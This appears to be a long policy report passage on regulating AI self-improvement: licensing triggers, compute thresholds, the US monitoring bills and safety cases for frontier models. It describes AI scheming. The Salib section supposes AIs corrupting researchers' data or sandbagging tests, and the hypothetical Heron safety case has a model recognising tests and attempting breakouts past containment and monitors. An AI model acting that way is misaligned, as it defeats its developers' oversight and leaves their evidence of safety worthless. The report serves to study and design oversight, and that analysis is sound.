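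A waiting period is easier to check, because the company's records show when training ended and when engineers began to use the model. But the law must still define which work has to wait and what counts as a new model. Otherwise a company could avoid the wait by updating Heron every week, in steps too small for any version to count as much more capable than the last.

### Evasion by nominal approval

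Suppose copies of Heron propose 2,000 changes to the company's training code each day, and a single engineer has to approve them. At one minute per change, this would take more than 33 hours, so the engineer approves the changes in batches. The company can still truthfully say that a person authorised every change.

A company can very easily evade a definition of self-improvement based on human involvement by having a person sign off on work that its AI agents do just as before. Definitions based on activity, capability or time do not have this weakness, because they do not depend on who approved the work. However, the definitions that spare ordinary programmers are the ones based on human involvement, so drafters must choose between covering those programmers and leaving companies an easy way to evade the law.

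The law could reduce the problem by defining review more strictly. Reviewers would need enough time and knowledge to understand a change, and the authority to refuse it. The company would have to record how long each review took and how many changes the reviewers rejected. An inspector could also plant a faulty change to see whether anyone noticed. These reviews would slow research, which most supporters of such a law want anyway. If the work became too advanced for any reviewer to understand, an honest reviewer would have to refuse it.

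The second half of Khanna's ban is easier to apply. A shutdown control is a specific piece of software, and an inspector can check whether a model changed it without deciding how much the model contributes to research. A model's "core objectives" are much harder to identify, because developers do not record them in a file that an inspector could compare with an earlier version.

### What an inspector could measure

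The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models had written over 80% of the code it accepted into its shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A company can count this automatically, but the count gives a thousand routine lines more weight than ten that contain a new idea, and it does not show who decided what to build.

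Anthropic came closer to measuring research in September, when it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That is a large rise for six months, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and an outsider using another method might get a very different number. Claude also did this work under human supervision, so a law that banned only self-improvement without people might not apply to it, though ControlAI's ban would cover all of it.

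Neither share measures how much faster research has become. Suppose coding used to take a third of a researcher's time, and AI now does 80% of the coding instantly. The researcher saves about 27% of the working day and can do about 1.36 times as much. For research to go twice as fast, AI would have to remove half of all the work, which includes planning, waiting for results and debating what they mean. This calculation leaves out experiments that nobody would have attempted without AI, so the true effect could be larger. But it explains how AI can write most of a company's code without doubling the speed of its research.

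METR's early November estimate, which found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, is a more direct measure of pace. It covers well-specified tasks, where an evaluator can tell whether the model succeeded. Much of the company's research has no such clear test, so the estimate does not establish a sustained doubling across all of it. Even a sustained doubling would not prove that a feedback loop had begun. If every new model made research twice as fast, but the next improvement took twice as much work to find, each generation would take as long as the last. Runaway progress requires research speed to grow faster than the work needed for each improvement, and an inspector would need figures from several generations to see whether it does.

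The amount of computing power that AI agents use for research is harder to misstate than survey results, because data centres already meter their chips. A cap like the one California's governor has recommended would depend on this figure. But the same chips serve customers and researchers, so the company would have to label each job honestly. Also, if the next model needs half as much computation for the same task, an unchanged cap would allow twice as much research.

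Logs are the best evidence of whether a reviewer's approval was only nominal. They can record who gave an instruction, what the agents did next and how many seconds the reviewer spent before accepting the work. But they are also very large and contain many trade secrets, and an agent with enough access might alter them. Khanna's plan would make it a crime for employees to disable logging. An inspector could use the computation figures to find the large projects, then read the logs from a sample of them. This seems more reliable than any single percentage that a company reports.

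### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

American inspectors currently have no general right to any of this information. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in late August 2026 to obtain some of it. Whitesides said that Washington was "essentially flying blind" (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). His office presented the bill as a response to "Pacing the Frontier", the letter signed by more than 1,300 AI company employees, and pointed out that no federal agency had known in advance about the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

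The bill is only four pages long and contains no ban, threshold or penalty. It would give the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that already tests models by agreement with their developers, a new duty to assess trends in AI's ability to do AI research. It would also set terms for the testing agreements. The director could not agree to test a frontier model before deployment unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to build it. The bill gives three examples of what the director could ask for:

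- a metric that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how far the developer used AI "without human review"
- a description of the method behind that estimate

Every such evaluation would also have to test whether the model can do AI research by itself. For Heron, the disclosures would show how much earlier models contributed to its development, and the test would show how much Heron might contribute to its successor. If NIST collected disclosures and test results from several companies over several generations of models, it would have much of the data needed to recognise a feedback loop.

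Asking for the method is sensible because the bill does not define "human review". One company might count every change that an engineer approved in a batch, while another might count only changes that someone had read. If both disclosed their methods, NIST could at least see that their estimates were not comparable.

A company can decline to take part, which weakens the bill. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that, according to Harrigan's office, participation would remain voluntary and the bill would create no new regulatory mandates. The text restricts the government more than the developer. If a company refused to disclose how it used AI, the director would have to give up the agreement, and NIST might learn less about the model than it does today. Companies that value a federal test would probably accept the terms, but the companies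 with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse. The test also takes place before deployment, and engineers may already have used the model internally for months by then.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would be compulsory for models designated by the Commerce Department. Developers would have seven days to report evidence that a model could autonomously speed up the development of more powerful AI. For the most serious reports, including evidence that a model could improve itself, the department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders. The bill would require companies to report what they discover, whereas the Monitoring Act would require the government to test for such capabilities. The two bills would work better together than alone.

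Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had raised the subject before either measure became prominent. In his May letter to the administration, *AI Next Steps Letter* (2026), he asked how the government could gain the expertise to assess models for automated AI research as well as for hacking. When President Trump set up voluntary testing for cyber capabilities in June, Banks supported the order. He also urged agencies to take account of the possibility that AI might improve itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). In August, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), he sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questions about the oversight of unreleased models, which are the most likely to be doing AI research.

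Banks's letters and the two House bills suggest that Republicans are more willing to monitor self-improvement than to ban it. On the left, the Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a special committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research.

### Whether a ban is worth its cost

Some people who share ControlAI's aims think that its ban on AI improving AI would add little safety and have serious drawbacks. The ban might prevent some disasters that ControlAI's three other prohibitions would not, such as a company accidentally creating a dangerous model during a sudden acceleration, or a malicious group using AI to build one sooner. But experts disagree about how likely such an accident is, and other measures seem better suited to stopping malicious groups, since people who intend to break the law will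 ignore this ban too.

A ban on self-improvement would hinder work that companies do every day. Frontier developers exist largely to do AI research, so they would fight the ban harder than almost any other rule, and legislators might dismiss the whole plan because of it. The critics would prefer a simpler scheme based on control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get round them. Under that scheme, developers could keep their tools, and the regulator would have something definite to check.

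ControlAI's best reply is that its other rules work only if the regulator has time to apply them, and the ban would provide that time. A ceiling on intelligence helps only if somebody measures a model before it exceeds the ceiling. A control evaluation goes out of date when a much stronger model replaces the one that was evaluated.

Both sides' arguments have become stronger since ControlAI published its plan in 2024. The rise in Anthropic's figures makes a sudden acceleration less hypothetical, but it also makes a broad ban far more disruptive, because AI is now part of nearly everything a developer does. The critics are right about the ban as ControlAI words it. Their case is much weaker against a narrower rule covering only capable models that work without genuine review, which would leave most everyday uses alone. A developer could still object that genuine review takes time, but it would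 then have to justify making changes that nobody at the company understood.

### Whether AI would choose to improve itself

A different objection is that the law would guard against something AI has good reason to avoid. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) starts from the standard argument that a very capable AI would endanger people if its goals differed from theirs. Salib, a law professor, points out that a stronger AI would endanger a weaker one in the same way. An AI that could build its own replacement would therefore have reason to wait until it knew how to control it. Salib uses words such as "fear" and "want" only as shorthand for how such a system would act.

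Copying its goals into the new system would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal because bending earned the reward. It then trains a better system with the same reward, and the new system discovers that casting paper clips in moulds is quicker. The new system makes more paper clips, but from the first AI's point of view it wastes metal that could have been bent. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value the keys themselves.

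In Salib's account, what happens next depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a stronger system with its own goals. He thinks recognising the risk is easiest, because most people can follow the argument but few can do advanced AI research. He thinks alignment is hardest, because only a few of the many ways to build a capable system produce the right goals. AI would then see the danger before it could improve itself, and would stop at about human level until it had solved alignment. People would have a fair chance of solving it first. He adds that several AIs might keep to such a pause better than rival companies do, for example by showing one another their code.

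The argument depends on AI having stable goals of its own and acting to protect them. A model that only carries out the tasks its developer sets has no such reason to refuse. Salib therefore excludes from his claim narrow AI tools that people use to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger. He also warns that people could push AI past human level themselves, including by running millions of cooperating copies. Companies are already much closer to these cases than to an AI that decides on its own to build a successor. The growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research shows that AI can contribute a great deal to its own replacement without choosing to, but it does not refute Salib, since people assigned and supervised that work.

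Even the outcome that Salib finds reassuring would be a problem for a regulator. He suggests that AIs might protect themselves by corrupting researchers' data or adding errors to their code. A model that did this would already be out of its developer's control. It would also have a reason to do badly on the test in the Monitoring Act, so a low score could mean either that the model couldn't do AI research or that it was hiding the ability.

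If he is right that capable AI is unlikely to improve itself on its own initiative, a law that bans only self-improvement "without human input" would permit the more likely danger, in which a company orders its models to improve themselves and approves the result.

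## Where should licences apply, and what should trigger them?

A licensing law can avoid some disputes over how to define self-improvement by applying to events that an inspector can observe. A government could require a licence when a developer acquires chips, trains a model, uses it internally, offers it to customers as a service, or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Licensing an earlier step can prevent more kinds of harm, but the regulator has less evidence about the model when it decides.

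### Five points in a model's life

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned American proposal that appears to date from 2023, would require a licence to hold more than about 1,000 specialised AI chips. It starts with hardware because anyone can upload a model anonymously. A regulator would struggle to control release without knowing who is training models, or to find secret training without knowing where the chips are. Such a licence could keep an unknown group from building a large model. It comes too late for chips that companies already own and for models that anyone can already download, and the regulator would learn little from it about what the holder will train.

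A hardware threshold also has to be low enough to cover sites that could quickly reach the training threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions that proposals use a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for data centres. A site just below that level could do 10^25 operations in little more than a day at full speed, so a developer could easily hide a run there of the size that ControlAI wants to license. ControlAI's own threshold for data centres is 1,000 times lower.

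A training licence can stop a dangerous model from being built, and it can require good security before there is a model to steal. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which would probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A training licence does little about people who adapt a model that is already public, because they need so little computing power that nobody would notice them.

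Licensing internal deployment could keep Heron away from the company's code and from work on its successor until somebody had tested it. By then, a thief may already have copied it, or it may have misbehaved during training. The law would also have to decide whether testing counts as deployment. If it does, the company needs a licence to gather the evidence for its licence, but if it doesn't, the rule won't cover an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. The simplest solution is to put the conditions for safe testing into the training licence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out what its duties mean for the everyday running of a model.

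A licence to release a model as a service comes too late to prevent theft of the model or accidents inside the company, but it can still prevent misuse by the public. Its requirements can also be fairly light, because the developer keeps control of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that the developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it, limit or cut off a user, improve the safeguards, and withdraw the model.

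None of those options is available for a copy that someone has downloaded. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 using less than $200 of computing. Testing the published model is therefore a poor guide to the versions that other people will make from it. Nobody can recall the copies once the weights are published, so before licensing the first release, a regulator would have to ask what the model could do after someone had deliberately removed its safeguards.

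Refusing that licence has drawbacks, because published weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and study it without the developer's permission. Toh and Jain would keep these benefits for less capable models and forbid public downloads only at the top tier. Strictness there seems reasonable, because a mistaken release cannot be undone.

### Comparing the triggers

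Wherever the law requires a licence, it needs a rule for deciding which developers must apply. The main options differ most in when anyone can tell whether a developer must apply.

| Trigger | When it is known | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Outsiders can check it | Only loosely related to danger |
| Measured capability | During or after training | Closest to the danger | Too late for a training licence; tests can miss abilities |
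| Spending or revenue | Spending before training, revenue after sales begin | Spares small firms | Misses cheap models, or laboratories with nothing to sell |
| Regulator's designation | Whenever the regulator learns of the model | Can catch exceptions | Needs expertise and invites disputes |

Regulators can't measure capability in time to make it the first trigger for a licence, though it would otherwise be the natural choice. Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when someone may already have stolen it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also argues against using tests as the first trigger, because no set of tests covers every risk.

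State laws already use revenue to decide which developers face the heaviest duties. That makes sense for paperwork but less for a licence, because a well-funded laboratory can build a dangerous model before it has any customers. A threshold based on spending avoids this problem but goes out of date faster than one based on computation, because it is affected by falling chip prices as well as better algorithms.

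Computation is the only one of the four that tracks capability reasonably well and is also available as a number before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that it was the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the European Commission's research service, explain how to calculate it. For a standard language model, the formula is:

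*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) active at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If Heron has 2 trillion active parameters and learns from 83 trillion tokens, the total is about 10^27 operations.

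An inspector can check this against the hardware. If the company runs 290,000 chips for 100 days, and each averages 40% of its top speed of 10^15 operations per second, the total also comes to about 10^27 operations. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, so they recommend that companies report both. They would have a company first notify the regulator three or four weeks before a big run, when it normally settles its plans for chips.

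*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls computation a very imperfect proxy for risk, further removed from it than capability is, and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. On that advice, a compute threshold should determine who has to apply for a licence, but the decision to grant one should rest on other evidence. The AI Act's compute threshold similarly creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing such risk. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), only one of the criteria in the relevant annex concerns computation.

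### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train will take only 10^25 ÷ *g*^*t* operations after *t* years. A fixed threshold will then miss some models that perform as well as those it used to cover.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
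|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

All of these rates appear in the literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from 3 to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6 times, with a range from 1 to 50.

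Their method shows why the range is so wide. They put many models' test scores on a single scale of capability and assumed that capability rises by a fixed amount, *k*, each time the logarithm of training computation rises by one. They attributed the part of capability that computation could not explain to better algorithms. At the frontier, that part grew by 0.297 a year, and their average for *k* was 0.168, so the yearly gain in efficiency was e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times. Because *k* is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the answer a lot. They estimated *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two families implied gains of four or five times a year and the third implied about 20 times, and they could not explain the difference.

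The rate also seems to depend on model size. One earlier estimate put the gain over a decade at 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that for very small models, trained with about 10^16 operations, the gain might be only 20 times, or 1.35 times a year. Most of the measured progress came from one change, the switch to the transformer architecture that language models now use. A regulator should therefore expect progress to be slow in some years and suddenly much faster in others.

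I would not trust any single rate here, but a threshold that nobody revises is a poor choice under nearly all of them.

### Later training and heavier use

A threshold also depends on which operations the law counts. The AI Act counts everything a developer does to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning (adapting a trained model) and generating synthetic training data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, left it unclear how to treat fine-tuning.

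Counting later training is fair when one company does all the work, but it is harder to do fairly when a second company adapts the first one's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. If the law counts only the second company's work, someone could make Heron much more dangerous and stay below 10^25 operations. Adding the original 10^27 would mean that even a student who fine-tunes Heron to write poetry needs a licence. A test of how much the adaptation increased the model's dangerous abilities would work better than either count.

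A model can often do better with more computation at the time of use, which engineers call inference. It can reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari suggests, with illustrative figures, that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 if the model used much more computation on each answer. This leaves a gap in the law, because none of the three threshold regimes he examines, in the EU, the United States and Britain, counts inference.

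*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of their training and inference computation. With equal weights, a model with a hundredth of another's training computation and a hundred times its inference computation would get the same score. Nobody knows before training how much inference computation future customers will use, so the formula suits a release licence better than a training licence. The release licence could limit how much computation the service uses on each task.

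Such a limit would also erode as computing needs fall. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled several estimates, giving most weight to the computation needed to run models, and estimated that needs fall by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5.

### Algorithms that escape the data-centre rules

One reader of *A Narrow Path* told ControlAI that the plan's main weakness was its reliance on monitoring large data centres, which does not easily stop progress in algorithms. *The Closing Window* describes how, as training becomes more efficient, governments could have to lower the threshold, and small clusters that nobody monitors could become enough to train dangerous models. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling computation would probably no longer be feasible.

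That point may be years away. A card that can do 10^14 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed for a year completes about 1.3 × 10^21 operations, roughly one 800,000th of what Heron needs. Efficiency gains would make up the difference in about 12 years if efficiency tripled each year, or in under eight years if it grew sixfold each year. This estimate ignores faster cards, which would shorten the time, and the card's limited memory, which would lengthen it. A criminal group or a small state with a few thousand chips would reach that point much sooner.

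The first reply is to adjust the threshold regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval, and Erben and colleagues suggest a review every six months. Unlike ControlAI, they would generally raise the threshold to follow the frontier, since the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- or fivefold a year. They would perhaps keep it at a tenth of the largest known run, and lower it only as a last resort.

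Those two aims conflict. Suppose Heron is the largest model today, so the threshold is 10^26 operations. After two years of fivefold annual growth, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^27, and Heron would no longer need a licence. A new model as capable as Heron would need between 2.8 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold. A rising threshold is a good way to find new dangers, since the first model with a new ability will usually be large, but a poor way to control dangers that regulators have already found.

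The second reply, capability tests, fills part of that gap. A regulator could require a licence for any model that passes a test such as designing pathogens, however little computation went into it. Erben and colleagues would also investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their reported computation. Neither measure helps with a small laboratory that never shows its model to anyone.

The third reply is to build controls into the chips. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* describes several:

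- a chip could report its location and stop working elsewhere
- it could connect only to approved chips, which would limit the size of a cluster
- it could do a set number of operations and then need a new permission
- it could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation used to train a model

The essay claims that current AI chips already have the features needed for a first version. The proposal would combine these controls with caps of 10^27 operations on the total computation behind a model's output and 10^20 operations per second on its running speed. Belfield describes a lighter check: an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run.

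Chip controls would make it harder to assemble a secret cluster, but they don't change how much computation a dangerous model needs. The essay acknowledges that as hardware improves, its rules would cover ever smaller clusters and eventually single processors, and that better algorithms might make computation largely irrelevant. So the objection is right about the long run. The measures offered in reply can still provide several years in which only large, visible organisations can build the most dangerous models, which is valuable if governments use the time.

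### Harmless models above the threshold

A threshold can also be set too low, so that developers of harmless models have to wait for permission. Erben and colleagues tried to forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 operations on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, because the current one would catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would spread the regulator's experts too thinly. They preferred that the regulator concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

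How much this error matters depends on what the threshold triggers. Notification is a small burden for the developer of a harmless model, but a licence requirement could leave the developer's chips idle for months and take up time that the regulator needs for a dangerous model. Small companies and research institutes would suffer most.

Governments have good reason to use two thresholds. They could set a low one, perhaps 10^25 operations of training compute, for notification, and require permission only above a much higher one or where there is specific evidence of danger. That evidence would be a forecast based on the developer's earlier models before training, and test results before release. Toh and Jain similarly would let the amount of compute move a model into a stricter tier but never justify a looser one. With two thresholds, a developer with a small but dangerous model would still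 need a licence, and most developers just above 10^25 would not have to wait for permission.

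## Can a regulator rely on a safety case?

A threshold determines only which developers must apply for a licence. The developer must still persuade the regulator that its model is safe enough, and several proposals would have it do so with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. A developer can therefore make a good case for a model that still carries some risk, and the regulator has to judge how much risk remains and whether the evidence supports that judgement.

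### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts from one top claim, for example that an oil platform is safe enough to operate. The claim holds only in a stated setting, which for the platform would include its crew, equipment and well pressure. The operator breaks the top claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or a calculation.

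A safety case has to include an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise an early AI template that gave evidence, but no such argument, for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks. A low score on a hacking test shows that the model did badly on the test, but the developer still has to explain why the model would also fail against a real network.

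Engineers then look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the case. A defeater may contradict a claim, discredit a piece of evidence, or break the link between the two. If nobody can answer it, the claim above it loses its support, and the top claim may lose its support too.

Many engineers draw a safety case as a diagram, so that a reader can trace any claim down to its evidence. Feakins and colleagues drew one for a frontier model. Its top claim is that the model does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the claims below it address the dangers that the model might deceive its developers about its goals or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. On the second danger, they note that the developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data. It therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests, finds that some still succeed, and adds another safeguard.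 After each step, the developer has to record the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. A fix can also create a new risk. For example, training a model on people's ratings tends to make it flatter them.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sorted the arguments that an AI developer could make into four families.

| Argument | What the developer must show | When it stops working |
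|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | The model gains a dangerous ability |
| Control | Containment and monitoring would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one | The model becomes able to defeat the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but would not | The model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching |
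| Deference | AI advisers with a good record judge the model safe | The advisers make the same mistake as the people they advise |

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. An inability argument is the easiest to check, because an assessor can set the model a task and see whether it fails. OpenAI, at least, can no longer rely on this argument for hacking. It determined in August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A safety case for using such a model has to rest mainly on control or trustworthiness.

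A safety case also depends on which harms count as catastrophic. Clymer and colleagues had in mind billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that misunderstands its goals becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that scale, and who should decide. A licensing law would have to answer both questions, or each developer would choose the harms its own model was least likely to cause.

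### A small case for internal deployment

Suppose Heron's developer wants 300 of its engineers to use the model for 90 days to write and test code. Heron would work in an isolated environment without internet access, and a monitoring system would record its actions. The top claim is that the chance of Heron causing serious harm outside the company in those 90 days is below the regulator's limit. Four claims support it.

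| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the ways in which Heron could cause serious harm from this setting | Outside specialists reviewed the list of hazards | Nobody has thought of the most important one |
| Heron very rarely attempts anything harmful | It made no harmful attempt in 3,000 tests | It may recognise the tests |
| Containment stops nearly all attempts | An expert team failed to break out in a month | Heron may be better at this than the team |
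| Staff would stop an attempt that got past containment | They stopped 97 of 100 staged incidents in time | Real attempts may be harder to notice |

The 3,000 tests are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model makes no harmful attempt in *n* independent tests, an assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is one attempt per 1,000 tasks. If the engineers give Heron 20,000 tasks a day, that rate would mean 20 attempts a day, or 1,800 in 90 days.

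The case therefore depends heavily on the other safeguards. Suppose containment stops 99% of attempts and staff stop 97% of the rest. Then 18 of the 1,800 attempts would get past containment, and there would be about a 42% chance that staff missed at least one. This calculation holds only if no single fault could defeat both safeguards. The 99% is also a guess, because a team's failure to break out in a month does not show what percentage of attempts containment would stop.

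Suppose an assessor then reads the test records and finds that Heron noted in 2,400 of the 3,000 tests that the situation looked artificial. Those tests reveal little about how it behaves in real work. The remaining 600 support only a weaker limit of one attempt per 200 tasks. At that rate, Heron could make up to 9,000 attempts in 90 days, including two or three that nobody stopped. If Heron also recognised the other 600 tests as artificial but did not mention it, the tests provide no limit. This doubt leaves the second claim unsupported, so the top claim fails too. The company could build new tests from its engineers' real work, or ask for permission to use Heron on far fewer tasks.

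### How an assessor would decide

British regulators have made this kind of decision for decades. Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Under regulations from 1992, an operator could not run an installation until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Nuclear operators also need permission at successive stages, such as construction, commissioning and operation. In both industries the operator writes the case and stays responsible for safety after the regulator accepts it.

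An assessor in this tradition would begin with what the case leaves out. For Heron, that means comparing the list of hazards with accidents at other companies, and the setting in the document with what the engineers actually do. AI companies have little practice at this. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

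The assessor would then repeat some of the tests and add others the company had not seen. British nuclear inspectors examine a sample of a safety case in depth rather than checking every page. For Heron, the claim about harmful attempts deserves most of that effort, since the whole calculation depends on it.

Someone also has to try to prove the safety case wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggested that a regulator should read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This objection is more about the term's history than about whether an opponent is useful. A developer's staff will naturally look for evidence that their model is safe, and an opponent has a reason to look for evidence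 that it isn't.

The assessor needs a limit on risk to make the final judgement. British regulators generally treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. They treat a risk below 1 in 1 million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator must reduce the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Lawyers call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable".

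These limits do not transfer easily to AI. A yearly chance of one in a million that an AI kills everyone would count as broadly acceptable for each individual, but it amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths a year. Feakins and colleagues point out that any chance of an existential catastrophe makes the severity look infinite, and they propose the British principle to avoid this problem. But if the harm is practically unlimited, the cost of hardly any precaution is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and a strict assessor would have to refuse approval. A legislature would do better to set a separate limit for catastrophes than to leave each assessor to choose one.

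An approval would turn the assumptions in the case into conditions. The company could use Heron for 90 days, with 300 engineers, 20,000 tasks a day, no internet access and working monitors. Changing any of these would require a new decision.

The regulator would also list the events that require a new review of the safety case. British offshore operators must review their safety cases thoroughly at least every five years, and nuclear operators about every ten. A frontier model may be obsolete within months, so Heron's case would have to be reviewed after any further training, a new tool, an attempt to cause harm, the discovery of a flaw in the containment, or a sign that the model can tell when it is being tested.

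### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases can also fail badly. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably began when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems, which wrote the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The review also criticised the ministry's project team and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, neither of which had caught the problem.

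Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". AI developers face the same temptation, since a company that has used a model for six months without an accident will find it easy to believe the model is safe. Feakins and colleagues think the early AI safety cases are at risk of paper safety because many of them focus on testing a finished model. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design. Testing only checks those decisions. A safety case that a company writes a week before release can describe earlier design decisions but not influence them.

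A regulator can reduce the danger by asking to see what the company changed because of the safety case. If the analysis of Heron's hazards did not change its training, permissions or release date, the company probably wrote the safety case to satisfy the regulator.

### What exists for AI

Britain's AI Security Institute began researching safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have published a sketch of a control argument and a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. These documents show what a case could look like, but none of them gives a regulator a standard that a case must meet. According to Mowshowitz, in *Astra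 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could help supply such a standard.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a legal duty to produce a safety case. A developer that signs it must justify in detail why the systemic risks of its model are acceptable, including the safety margins that remain. It must also describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed. These are the main parts of a safety case, and describing the conditions in advance is especially useful because it makes the developer list its own defeaters. But the AI Office receives the justification without having to approve it. OpenAI also reads the duty as only partly covering internal use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian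 law, covers externally deployed models, and internal ones "in some cases" where a model might circumvent oversight.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, went further. It said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company did not claim that anyone could yet make such a case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

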